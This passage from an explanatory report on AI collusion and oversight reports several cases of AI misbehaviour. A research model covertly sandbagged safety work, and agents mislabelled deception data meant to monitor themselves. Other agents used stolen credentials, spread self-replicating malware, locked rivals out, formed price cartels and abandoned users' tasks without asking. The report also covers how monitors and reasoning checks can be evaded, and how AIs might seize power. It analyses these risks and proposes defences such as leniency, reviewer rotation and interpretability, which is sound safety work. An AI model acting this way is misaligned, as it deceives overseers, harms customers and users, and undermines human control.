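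The drop accompanied the model's ethical doubts about the work. Some safety research sounds bad out of context, such as training a model to evade monitors so that people can build better monitors. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused to help shut down a peer, which left people free to disagree or find another way. Astra's doubts may have been just as sincere, but the company would have used the results.

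Covert underperformance doesn't seem inevitable in capable models, since GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap on the same comparison. In Astra, the gap grew during reinforcement learning, though OpenAI couldn't find the exact cause. There is also no sign that Astra was helping another AI, so a developer that had ruled out every form of collusion would still have had weaker safety research than it thought.

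*SurvAIval* includes a small experiment in which the AI had a more direct interest in doing poor work. Agents labelled transcripts as honest or deceptive to provide training data for a probe, a detector that looks for signs of deception inside a model. The agents mislabelled 21% of the deceptive transcripts when the probe was going to monitor the labelling agent itself, compared with 7% when it was going to monitor a different agent or a human employee.

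The agents didn't favour other AIs over people, so solidarity between AIs doesn't explain the result. They made more labelling errors when the detector was meant to be used on them. These errors are hard to notice afterwards because the detector is a probe trained on those labels, and if it has learned to overlook some kinds of deception, it will classify them as honest.

### The investigators who depended on GPT-5.6 Sol

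Several of these problems arose at once when Wijk and colleagues investigated the July incident. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), so the investigators gave most of the reading to teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents, using about $400,000 of computing. But some of the agents in the incident were also GPT-5.6 Sol, and 122 of the transcripts in one set of 1,196 were Sol's. Sol was therefore helping to judge copies of itself, along with the research model those copies had worked with.

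The investigators knew Sol better than most customers would, because METR (2026) had independently evaluated it in June with access to its private reasoning. They still had trouble supervising it. Sol produced well over a thousand pages of analysis that was hard to follow and often buried the most important findings. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators spot-checked what they could, but had to rely substantially on Sol's own account for the rest.

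The investigators also found Sol too charitable, because it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen login details to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with an innocent description. It had obtained approval from the message board, which consisted of other agents taking part in the attack. Sol's summary didn't make clear that the agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second Sol agent look again, it suggested that the first had, if anything, made the behaviour sound too worrying, because the agent had the board's approval and, for all it knew, the project's owner might have approved too.

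A second opinion from the same model moved the assessment further in the wrong direction. Wijk and colleagues saw no direct lie from either agent and have no specific evidence that either played down the deception on purpose. Sol may have been sympathetic, careless, or inclined to find the transcript's reasoning natural because it would have reasoned the same way, and these explanations are hard to tell apart from the outside.

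The investigators think that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of Sol's errors, but that they could not have done the investigation in the time they had without AI. They also couldn't rule out that Sol had lied to them. In July it had cooperated with other agents on things it knew were unwanted, and they worried that reading so much of this cooperation might make it more inclined to do the same. They noticed no specific lie in its analysis, but they aren't confident they would have caught one.

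## Why rivalry between AIs need not protect people

Suppose two misaligned AIs restrain each other, as people who favour rivalry between AIs hope. Neither colludes with the other or goes easy on it, and each is strong enough to stop the other from taking over. This only keeps either AI from dominating the other. People could still lose their say over the future to both AIs, or get hurt while the AIs fight.

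### No single human rules the chimpanzees

Human institutions compete hard with each other, but this gives chimpanzees no say in what happens to their forests. If two logging companies go to court over a forest, the chimpanzees there may gain some time while the case lasts, but they won't get the forest, whichever company wins.

Carlsmith thinks people's position becomes precarious once the most capable AIs seek power in unintended ways and also drive most of the world's growth. Neither condition depends on how many AIs there are or whether they cooperate.

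Competition could even help bring about the first condition. Safe methods may be more expensive or perform worse, in which case a developer that uses them falls behind one that doesn't. People who try to defend themselves against badly behaved AIs with well-behaved ones would have the same disadvantage. The second condition takes away much of people's leverage. A government can threaten to switch off an AI if the country can manage without it, but the threat is much weaker if AIs run the factories and the electrical grid.

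Carlsmith calls the comparison with chimpanzees "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but never controlled what happened to mice, so intelligence alone doesn't determine who has power. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people build AIs and can influence what they become. This difference is important, but it is less comforting if the AIs are misaligned, because people have then already tried to shape them and failed.

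Carlsmith imagines an AI with so many backup copies that people could get rid of it only by shutting down the internet or destroying every computer. People might instead settle for a share of power and agree to leave the AI some limited domain. Carlsmith thinks things would already be "quite dire" by then, and he doubts the arrangement would be stable. An AI with long-term goals that has taken power against people's wishes still has reasons to take more, and it will keep getting chances as long as it exists.

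A rival AI could in principle enforce the arrangement, but it only has a reason to when the first AI's gains threaten the rival. Suppose two AIs each control 35% of the world's computers and people control the other 30%. If each AI takes two percentage points from people every year, the AIs stay level and neither has much reason to object, even though people will control no computers after seven and a half years.

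### Who gets to bargain

Powerful rivals may also find it easier to make deals with each other than with anyone weaker, even if they hate each other. Imagine that two industrial nations both want to colonise a tribe's land. The nations are old enemies and have nothing in particular against the tribe. The tribe's leader knows where the resources are, so he offers to guide one nation to them and help it trap the other, in return for protection.

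That nation would gain by accepting. But its envoys see the leader only occasionally, and each conversation is slow because they have so little in common. They see the other nation's envoys all the time. At one of those meetings, an envoy hints at the tribe's offer in order to win an unrelated point. The other nation now suspects a trap, which makes the trap less useful. After a few more meetings, both nations know what the leader is planning, and the second nation makes a counter-offer. It might give way on a trade treaty, a concession the tribe could never match. The first nation accepts, and the two nations divide the land.

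Neither nation set out to side with the other. At each meeting, the people present could improve the terms for themselves, and the tribe missed most of the meetings. Humans would be at a greater disadvantage with AIs, which could exchange thousands of proposals before a government minister had read the first. AIs might also state terms more precisely and check them better, though today's neural networks are too opaque for AIs to verify each other's intentions.

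The price-fixing agents in Anthropic's experiments are a small example of rivals reaching a deal at someone else's expense, in this case their customers'. Between three and eight agents sold goods they had bought at the same wholesale price, and each was supposed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. They also colluded when the researchers removed every direct means of communication, by watching a public board of listings and matching each other's prices to the penny. Faster communication may give powerful AIs an advantage over people, but these agents were able to collude without it.

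### What colonial history shows

One objection to the story about the tribe is that colonial powers mostly fought each other. They raced for territory and cooperated little, and native peoples sometimes benefited from taking sides. On this view, the Cherokee did much better than the Pequot or the Susquehannock partly because of the allies they chose. The Cherokee did fare better for a long time, but the United States forced most of them off their land in the 1830s.

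Historians support much of this. Adelman and Aron argue in *From Borderlands to Borders* that competition between Britain, France and Spain allowed native peoples around the Great Lakes, the lower Missouri and the Rio Grande to deflect the empires from their original plans. Relations in these contested areas were more inclusive than elsewhere. When nation states replaced the competing empires and settled their borders, the peoples in between had far fewer options. The historian Richard White called the earlier accommodation a "middle ground". Deloria (2018) explains in *What Is the Middle Ground Anyway* that such accommodation occurs when power is roughly equal and breaks down when power shifts decisively to one side.

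The Iroquois quickly lost their leverage when the side they had backed won, because the victory made them dispensable. *The Divided Ground* (Taylor, 2006) describes how they had played Britain and France against each other to stay independent, receive more presents and trade in two markets. They then helped Britain attack French Canada, but did not expect the French to collapse so completely. The Mohawks, one of the Iroquois nations, lost about 100 warriors, half of their men. By the summer of 1761 the French were gone, and settlers and speculators were after Mohawk land. A British general explained that the Iroquois saw "the Balance of Power broke, and their own Consequence at an End".

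In a simple model, a third party can change the outcome between two rivals only if its strength is greater than the gap between theirs. Suppose the rivals have strengths of 50 and 45, and the third party has a strength of 10. The weaker rival wins with the third party's help and loses without it, so both rivals want that help. If both rivals become ten times stronger, the gap grows to 50 and the third party's 10 can no longer change the outcome, even though the rivals are as evenly matched as before. People could therefore lose their leverage just because both AIs improved, whereas the Iroquois lost theirs because one of the rivals collapsed.

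Even an ally that still matters can be abandoned when the fighting ends. Britain relied on native allies to defend Upper Canada in the War of 1812, then abandoned them to American expansion in the peace treaty, although the United States was in a weak position. Commonplace, a history journal, quotes the chief Little Crow's complaint to the British that "you make peace for yourselves, leaving us to obtain such terms as we can". Something similar happens to the tribe in the story, except that Britain and the United States really had fought each other first.

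Colonial powers also cooperated more than the objection implies. *Expansion alongside integration* (Schär and Toivanen, 2024) argues that nineteenth-century European conquest depended on collaboration across imperial borders as well as on rivalry. Much of this collaboration involved no treaty. Poles and Serbs served several empires as soldiers, sailors and missionaries, a family of Swiss watchmakers invested in mining in southeast Africa, and the empires learned methods from one another. Rival AIs could similarly help each other without making a deal, by copying whatever works against people.

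Being caught between two rivals can also be dangerous. Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, found that states in this position, called buffer states, were significantly more likely to disappear than other states. Each rival fears that the other will conquer the buffer and grow stronger, and neither can credibly promise to leave it alone. Two AIs could have the same problem with anything valuable that people still control. An AI that would otherwise let people run a chip factory might seize it so that its rival can't. Some buffer states do survive. Siam lost territory to Britain and France but kept its independence, and Fazal found that the violent conquest of whole states almost stopped after 1945.

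On balance, the colonial record supports the objection while the rivals are evenly matched and need help, but after that it supports the story about the tribe. We can't infer from it how long that period would last with AIs. Native peoples in some regions used imperial rivalry for generations, whereas an AI's capabilities can change a great deal in a few months. But people start out with a kind of control over AIs that no tribe had over the empires, because they own the data centres and power stations that the AIs need and can still decide which AIs to build.

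### Three agents and one server

Rival AIs may also fail to reach any deal, as often happened in Anthropic's experiment on turf wars between Claude agents with incompatible instructions. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model. In each four-hour run, three copies of the model, each with its own machine, had to port a program on a fourth machine to a different language.

Copies of every model quickly came to see the others as saboteurs. They protected their own work and attacked the other agents' work with increasingly aggressive, self-replicating malware. Some disguised their malicious code as another agent's. One Mythos Preview agent considered locking the others out and recognised that this was "potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed that harm against the prospect of an endless fight that would make the system unusable.

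In many runs, one agent ended the fight by locking the others out. In some runs, all but one agent gave up. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended by force or hadn't ended when time ran out. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs, though in some of these an agent first won by force and later reversed what it had done. Anthropic warns that more capable models aren't necessarily more cooperative and can take forceful action more quickly.

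Many of the truces went as a developer would want, with the agents apologising, removing their malicious code and asking for a person to step in. But in several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled the dispute themselves by holding a contest to see which language made the program perform best. The agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral to the others but probably favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The losers conceded gracefully and gave up the tasks their users had set them, without any of the agents asking those users.

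The researchers set up the conflict deliberately, inspired by behaviour they had seen in real use. Copies of one model can turn against each other when they have incompatible tasks, so a developer can't assume that copies will always side with each other. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, expects that as training makes agents more eager to finish their tasks, subtler mistakes could set off this kind of conflict.

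Agents can also ruin a shared resource without attacking anybody. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that asked for access 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted only 117 jobs. A person who needed the same system would have had little chance of getting through.

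An open fight is at least easier to notice than collusion. An engineer whose program keeps changing language will probably investigate. Carlsmith thinks early misbehaviour by weak AIs is a useful warning, because people can still contain it and have time to respond. But he thinks it too optimistic to rely on such warnings, since more capable AIs will be better at predicting which attempts people would catch.

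Training AIs to get along could reduce conflict but make collusion more likely. Anderson notes that agents trained to take orders from other agents may drop their own task for one that a group gives them. Training them to stand up to other agents is also risky. In a simulated market, Claude models trained to run businesses and resist hostile agents lied, formed cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. These behaviours disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8. Customers lost out both when the agents cooperated in cartels and when they ruthlessly refused refunds.

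### When powerful AIs can't agree

People can usually repair a damaged program from a backup. But more powerful AIs might fight over resources or territory with weapons, and then a failed negotiation could be a catastrophe in itself. A research agenda from the EA Foundation includes destructive conflict and coercion among the cooperation failures it aims to prevent. It also includes social dilemmas, where each party does what is best for itself and everyone ends up worse off, much as in the flooded job system.

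Torges compares the danger to the Cuban Missile Crisis. The American and Soviet governments both regarded total nuclear war as a moral catastrophe and still came close to starting one. He argues that making Kennedy and Khrushchev superintelligent wouldn't have guaranteed a better outcome, because some bargaining problems have no single correct answer for a cleverer negotiator to find.

In the example of Fearon's model, AIs A and B both preferred a deal to war if A got between 0.5 and 0.7 of the world's computers. They still have to agree on a share, and A would like 0.7 while B would like A to have 0.5. If each irrevocably commits to a limit picked at random from that range, without knowing the other's, then half the time A will demand more than B is willing to give. They then fight, even though both would have preferred any share in the range to war.

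Two AIs, A and B, may also disagree about what is fair. Suppose one deal is worth 8 to A and 3 to B, and another is worth 5 to each. The first has the larger total and the second is more equal, so each AI can give a principled argument for the deal it prefers. An AI might choose war over an offer it considers unfair, because a commitment to refuse such offers makes it harder to exploit. It could acquire this commitment in training or by imitating people.

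People's ideas of fairness vary a lot. Torges cites studies of a game in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, which leaves both with nothing. Western university students usually offered between 42% and 48% on average. Across fifteen small-scale societies, average offers ranged from 25% to 57%. AIs from separate developers might have learned equally different standards, and might discover the difference only when an offer fails. They could also hold different beliefs about each other, so that one makes a serious threat and the other thinks it is bluffing.

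AIs might avoid war because very capable ones could be good at working out who would win, and could then agree on terms that reflect this. Torges accepts that many AIs may be reasonable enough to agree on a principle for dividing things. But any principle favours one side, so they have to bargain over the principle first, and that can fail too. Binding promises don't necessarily prevent conflict either. They would make it easier for two AIs to keep a deal against people, but *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, warns that they could also let AIs lock in incompatible demands.

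The AIs might lose much less from a war than people would. In Fearon's model, the range of acceptable deals is as wide as the two fighters' combined losses, and harm to bystanders doesn't count. If each AI kept backups in many places and expected to lose only 0.01 of the value of what they were fighting over, instead of 0.1, the range would shrink from 0.2 to 0.02. The AIs would then have much less room for error in agreeing on a deal, even if the war would leave a continent without food or electricity. Carlsmith points out that AIs may need very different conditions from people to survive, and that biological weapons wouldn't harm them. Two AIs at war might therefore lack human enemies' reason for sparing air and farmland, which is that both sides depend on them.

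A war could also turn other AIs against people. Carlsmith notes that a misaligned AI may behave well for a long time because seizing power isn't yet worth the risk, and that this could change once other misaligned AIs have disrupted civilisation badly enough. Such disruption would make a code-reviewing AI more likely to succeed in a bid for power and less likely to receive the reward the company promised. If it had reported every planted weakness for years only because that was the better option, it might have no reason to report the next one.

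## What would make the check more reliable

A company that has one AI review another's code can reward the reviewer more for honest reports, make it harder for the two AIs to coordinate, or depend less on a reviewer that may be misaligned. Governments have used versions of the first two remedies against human cartels for decades.

### Making it safe to confess

A firm that wants to leave a price-fixing cartel risks the same fine as the other members if it confesses. Leniency programmes solve this problem by usually waiving the fine for the first firm to confess, provided it supplies evidence. Later confessors get smaller reductions, and firms that stay silent pay the full fine.

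*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* gives the example of a group of truck makers that the European Commission fined €2.93 billion in 2016. MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. Daimler, Iveco and Volvo/Renault got reductions that depended on when and how much they cooperated. Immunity can therefore be worth a great deal to a firm, but the case can't show how much leniency reduces collusion, since nobody can count the cartels that stay hidden. Paying informers may also help, as American experience in financial regulation suggests that giving them a share of the fines can substantially increase the number of good tips.

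Suppose two AIs have been approving each other's harmful changes. Continued silence is worth 6 to each, allowing for the risk of an audit, and exposure costs 20. Without leniency, an AI that confesses also loses 20, so neither has a reason to do it. Now suppose the first to confess loses nothing, and that if both confess, each has an even chance of being first. If x is the chance that the other AI confesses, then

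value of keeping quiet = 6(1 − x) − 20x = 6 − 26x

value of confessing = −10x

Confessing is better than staying silent once x is above 37.5%. Leniency therefore depends partly on each AI suspecting that the other will confess, and two AIs that trust each other completely can ignore it. If the company also gives the first confessor a reward of 8, confessing is worth 8 − 14x, which is better than silence whatever the other AI does.

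Copies of one model may be much harder to turn against each other. If each copy expects the other to choose as it does, it compares a payoff of 6 if both stay silent with −10 if both confess, or −6 with the payment, so both stay silent. The company could give immunity and a reward above 6 to every AI that confesses, but then neither would gain by confessing first, and the company would have to reward each confession.

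*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms* also suggests giving some agents a bounty for reporting others, paid once a person or an automated overseer has verified the report. Another suggestion, protecting informers from retaliation, comes from a 2023 proposal for pricing programs. In that proposal, a regulator guarantees the income of the first program to cut its price, but pays only if the others retaliate with price cuts of their own. If the guarantee works, the cartel collapses and the regulator pays nothing. A company could similarly promise to compensate a reviewer for any losses from retaliation.

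Verifying reports is probably the hardest part of applying leniency to AIs. A human informer can hand over emails, whereas an AI may offer only its own summary of what happened, and a dishonest AI could accuse an innocent one. A code reviewer is better placed than most, because it can point to a line and explain what the line does. But the AI that wrote the code could plant minor weaknesses for the reviewer to report. The reviewer would then collect the bounty and gain a good reputation while a serious weakness got through. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms* warns of a similar trick, in which agents take turns colluding and reporting. An AI may also have learned to collude without representing what it does as collusion, in which case it may not know it has anything to confess.

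### Promises an AI could believe

Leniency removes a reason to stay silent, and a company can also offer the reviewer something it wants. Carlsmith, in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, describes five challenges for such offers. Two of them already came up in the reviewer's calculation: an AI that can easily take over can also take whatever people offer it, and an AI with unlimited wants may want more than people can reasonably offer.

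The company also has to work out what the reviewer wants, which is difficult if the reviewer is hiding its goals. Carlsmith suggests offering things that are useful for almost any goal, such as limited control over a secure group of computers, or a say in what happens to future copies of the AI. A power-seeking AI would try to take these same things, so the company has to make sure they are safe to give. Alternatively, the company could store a copy of the AI and reward it once researchers have better tools for finding out what it wanted.

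An offer can also reveal something about the AI. Suppose a reviewer has always claimed that it only wants to help users. The company offers it free computing time and promises not to punish or retrain it for how it uses that time. If the reviewer accepts and starts a strange project of its own, the company has learned that the claim was false and has a better idea of what to offer next.

Another challenge is to make cooperation more attractive without also making a bid for power more attractive. Giving every reviewer free computers, for example, could help disloyal reviewers as much as loyal ones. A company can avoid this by paying only for reports whose evidence people can check themselves. Carlsmith notes that even unconditional legal protections can favour cooperation, because they would be worth little to an AI that had overthrown the legal order.

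The remaining challenge is credibility, which Carlsmith divides into making a promise true and giving the AI enough evidence that it's true. A company controls its own systems, so it can easily keep a promise about how it will treat the reviewer next week. Guaranteeing a payment in twenty years is much harder, because the company may have new owners by then. To provide evidence, Carlsmith suggests a channel to the AI that nobody ever uses to deceive it. The company would have to give up some useful tests, because even one fake offer through the channel would give the AI a reason to doubt the next real one.

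### Contracts, property and the right to sue

Courts could make some of these promises easier to believe. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose letting human-level AIs make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as companies can. Their argument is about human safety and doesn't depend on whether AIs are conscious.

The law treats an AI as its developer's property. If the AI's goals overlap with the developer's by 40% and a replacement's would overlap by 80%, the developer will want to replace it. The AI can foresee this and has a reason to resist, which gives people a reason to act first. Threatening the AI with penalties does little, because it already expects people to switch it off.

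A simple game with invented payoffs shows how trade could change this. One side, either people or the AI, gets:

| | The other side keeps the peace | The other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the peace | 3 | 0 |
| Attack | 5 | 2 |

Each side gets 2 more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 2 each, although peace would have given them 3 each. If trade raises the value of mutual peace from 3 to 10, keeping the peace is better for a side that thinks the other is at least 29% likely to do the same. Both sides may still attack if each expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein accept this, and think that granting the rights would help signal that people intend to cooperate.

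They don't think a court could enforce a treaty between people and AIs, because after a serious breach there might be nobody left to sue. They rely instead on a very large number of ordinary bargains, such as computing power in exchange for a cancer treatment. A right not to be switched off wouldn't achieve the same thing, because it benefits the AI only at people's expense and people would be tempted to withdraw it later.

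Trade also requires people to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants to find prime numbers and could maintain its own servers better than people can. It might still hire people, because any computing power it spent on maintenance would not be available for finding primes. They acknowledge that the rights would do little good if this advantage ran out.

An enforceable contract would make the company's offer easier for a code reviewer to believe. But if AIs could own property, the AI that wrote the code could pay the reviewer in advance, perhaps disguising the bribe as an ordinary purchase, instead of relying on a promise the reviewer might doubt. A company that let AIs own property would therefore need to watch payments between them.

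Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs any general right to improve themselves, copy themselves or keep their affairs private. They worry about copying because an AI that can easily coordinate with many copies of itself may no longer have enough reason to keep the peace. Privacy would let AIs hide new abilities, and uncertainty about each side's strength makes conflict more likely.

### Warnings without penalties

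Telling AIs that somebody is watching would be an easier way for a company to seek much of this benefit, but such warnings generally reduced collusion only slightly in the experiment that *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* describes. Two copies of a small DeepSeek model set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds, and the researchers repeated the game 20 times for each version of the instructions. Each unit cost $1 to make. Full competition would have led to a price of about $1.47, and a perfect cartel would have charged about $1.93.

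The researchers measured collusion by profit, where 0 was the competitive level and 1 was the level of a perfect cartel. They told some agents only to maximise long-run profit. They told others also that raising prices together is often profitable, and they explicitly ordered a third group to collude. The warnings said the government was monitoring the agents' behaviour, their thoughts or both.

| Warning | Maximise profit | Hint to collude | Order to collude |
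|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| Behaviour monitored | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Thoughts monitored | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Both monitored | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

The fall from 0.44 to 0.28 could be due to chance, since the 95% intervals overlap. Chance is a less likely explanation for the rise from 0.32 to 0.62, because its 95% intervals don't overlap. It isn't clear why a warning about thoughts would have this effect.

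These results may not carry over to stronger models. When the researchers told the small model to avoid collusion, it raised its average price to $1.90 and made less profit, which left both customers and firms worse off. GPT-5.4 followed the same instruction almost perfectly, and its score fell from 0.20 to zero. A capable reviewer may respond to warnings more sensibly than the DeepSeek model did, but if it has its own goals, it might also be better at judging whether anyone is watching.

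Penalties that a program enforces can work much better than a written ban. In *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), pairs of models ran firms that each decided how much of two products to make. Left alone, the models often divided the market so that each firm dominated one product. Giving them a written ban on this brought no reliable improvement. In another version, a program examined the public market results and gave offending firms a warning, then a fine, then a suspension, with ways to return to good standing. Severe collusion fell from 50% of runs to 5.6%.

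A self-interested agent stops colluding if

chance of a penalty × size of the penalty ≥ gain from colluding

If collusion brings in an extra 10 per round and the program penalises it a quarter of the time, the penalty has to be at least 40 to cancel the gain. This may explain why fines achieved little in the DeepSeek experiment, where a copy of the model acted as a warden with instructions to fine the firms as little as possible. The fines took about 4% of the firms' profits, whereas collusion without a warden had raised profits about 23% above the competitive level.

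Another experiment, in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), combined a warning with a penalty. An overseer scored sellers' messages for collusion in each round, and the penalty limited every seller to five-character messages. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), this oversight reduced collusion, while pressure from an authority figure increased it.

Hidden weaknesses in code are harder to deter with penalties. The program in *Institutional AI* could see every firm's output, but a planted weakness may never be found, so the penalty has to be very large to make up for the small chance that it is applied. The penalty also has to matter to the AI. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms* lists possible sanctions, such as lower scores in training, fewer tools and exclusion from valuable work. But a developer can change a penalised model by 1% and release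 it under a new name, and nobody has settled whether the penalty should still apply. It is also unclear whom to penalise when two AIs have drifted into collusion and there is no decision to collude in either one's records.

### Making coordination harder

Regulators also change market rules to make cartels harder to run. In an open auction, bidders can signal to each other and immediately punish anyone who breaks a deal. If they submit sealed bids, a member can undercut the cartel before the others notice. When container shipping companies seemed to be using public announcements to coordinate price rises, the European Commission made them stop announcing prices they weren't committed to. In France, three mobile phone companies avoided offering cheap plans until a fourth entered the market in 2012, and then all three launched budget brands.

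A company that uses one AI to review code written by another could hide which AI reviewed a change, or give the writer delayed and less detailed feedback. The writer would then take longer to learn whether a reviewer was willing to collude. But the writer also needs prompt, specific feedback to fix honest mistakes, and limits on communication can make it harder for an AI to report its partner. The company can avoid the second problem by keeping a separate channel for reports to people.

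Regulators rotate their staff so that nobody becomes too close to the firms they supervise. An AI company can rotate its reviewing models with every change. Suppose it has five reviewing models, one of which would collude, while each of the others misses 30% of planted weaknesses. The model writing the changes needs to get five weaknesses past review, each in a separate change. If the company picks one reviewer at random and keeps it, all five get through about 20% of the time. If it picks again at random for each change, all five get through about 1.6% of the time.

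This assumes that the honest reviewers miss different things, and that one report is enough to stop the writer. Rotation could also backfire if a model expects to be replaced soon and has nothing left to lose, like some of the volunteers in the July incident. A company could reduce this risk by promising to store retired reviewers and reward them later for reports that turn out to be true.

Rotation works best when the reviewers differ. A model from another developer probably has different habits, and if it is misaligned, it may well have different goals. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms* cites a 2025 study by Keppo and colleagues in which more agents and greater variety among them reduced collusion among language models.

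A company can get only so much variety by using models from different developers, however. Developers train on much of the same public text, and their best models tend to make the same mistakes and give the same answers to open questions. Half of the pairings in *Institutional AI* combined models from different developers. Without enforcement, the average collusion score over all pairings was 3.1 on a scale from 0 to 4. Even if every pair of copies scored 4, the mixed pairs must have averaged at least 2.2, assuming Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran each pairing equally often. That is above the threshold for moderate collusion.

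Training the reviewer on different data from the writer could help with blind spots, but the developer would have to give up some useful data to do so. It may be easier to change the tasks the reviewer is trained on. OpenAI had trained the main model in the July incident to collaborate with other agents, and a developer could leave that training out of a model meant only for review. The reviewer would then be less useful in a team, and nobody has shown that leaving out the training would change its goals.

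### Evidence that doesn't rest on an AI's word

Even a varied set of reviewers leaves the company relying on what AIs choose to report. Some evidence depends less on their honesty. For example, Carlsmith recommends formal verification where possible, which means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property. A small conventional program can check the proof, so the AI that wrote the proof doesn't have to be trustworthy. But people have to state the right property, and the verified program can still have weaknesses that the property doesn't cover.

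Developers can also read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, but they have to be careful how they use it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share it took without saying so rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so the drop didn't show that the model had stopped taking them. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Similarly, training a reviewer never to write about collusion might produce one that colludes without writing about it.

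Written reasoning can mislead even when nobody has penalised it. In the DeepSeek experiment, researchers directly changed the small model's internal activity, which raised its collusion score from 0.01 to 0.78. Seven models, including the same small DeepSeek model, judged the reasoning, and none reliably detected the change. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* also concludes that reading a model's reasoning isn't enough to detect collusion. In one study it covers, the model whose reasoning best reflected its behaviour still charged more than the competitive price.

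The experiment gives some reason for hope, because the same technique could make the model compete almost perfectly. The researchers built the technique from 50 examples of reasoning that led towards collusion and 50 that led towards competition. They could find these examples because they could calculate the competitive price. To do the same for hidden weaknesses in code, a developer would first have to know which approvals were dishonest.

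Anthropic is working on a more general way to look inside models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but that translating its internal activity into text is proving feasible. Anthropic is basing production monitors on tools of this kind. The tools could show that a reviewer had noticed a weakness before approving the change, even if it never mentioned the weakness in its reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

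Even with these tools, another AI would probably have to read most of the translations, because there are tens of thousands of changes a day, and it could misread or ignore them. People would also have to check that the translations were accurate. Still, it would probably be harder for a reviewer to deceive the company, because it would have to hide its knowledge from the tool as well as write a misleading report.

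### What Carlsmith would rely on instead

Carlsmith thinks several precautions could help with comparatively weak reviewers. For example, the company could insert deliberately bad changes to see whether the reviewer flags them, or have people and trusted AIs read some of the same code. A colluding reviewer would then have to be at least somewhat sneaky.

He is much less confident about superintelligent AIs. People would use other AIs to oversee such a system because it may find ways to gain power that people can't foresee or recognise. But it may also find ways to collude with its overseers that people would miss, and blocking that collusion would take superhuman help that people could trust. He calls relying on untrusted AIs to oversee a superintelligence without such help "extremely dicey", though he still thinks they might make a takeover somewhat harder.

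He would rather build oversight from people and AIs that are too weak to be scheming, and he gives GPT-4 as an example. GPT-4 is far behind the models that write code in 2026 and would miss many weaknesses that a newer reviewer would catch. But a weaker reviewer that makes independent mistakes can be a better check than a stronger one that shares the writer's blind spots. Weak AIs can also take over parts of a job, so that people depend on a stronger AI's honesty in fewer places.

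The next step in Carlsmith's plan is to use AIs of roughly human ability, which could do a great deal of safety research but couldn't overpower people who took precautions. He thinks people could rely largely on restrictions and rewards to keep these AIs safe, mainly so they could use them to learn how to give the next generation safe goals. He thinks people need a mature science of this by the time they build superintelligence, so that at least some of the AIs overseeing it deserve trust.
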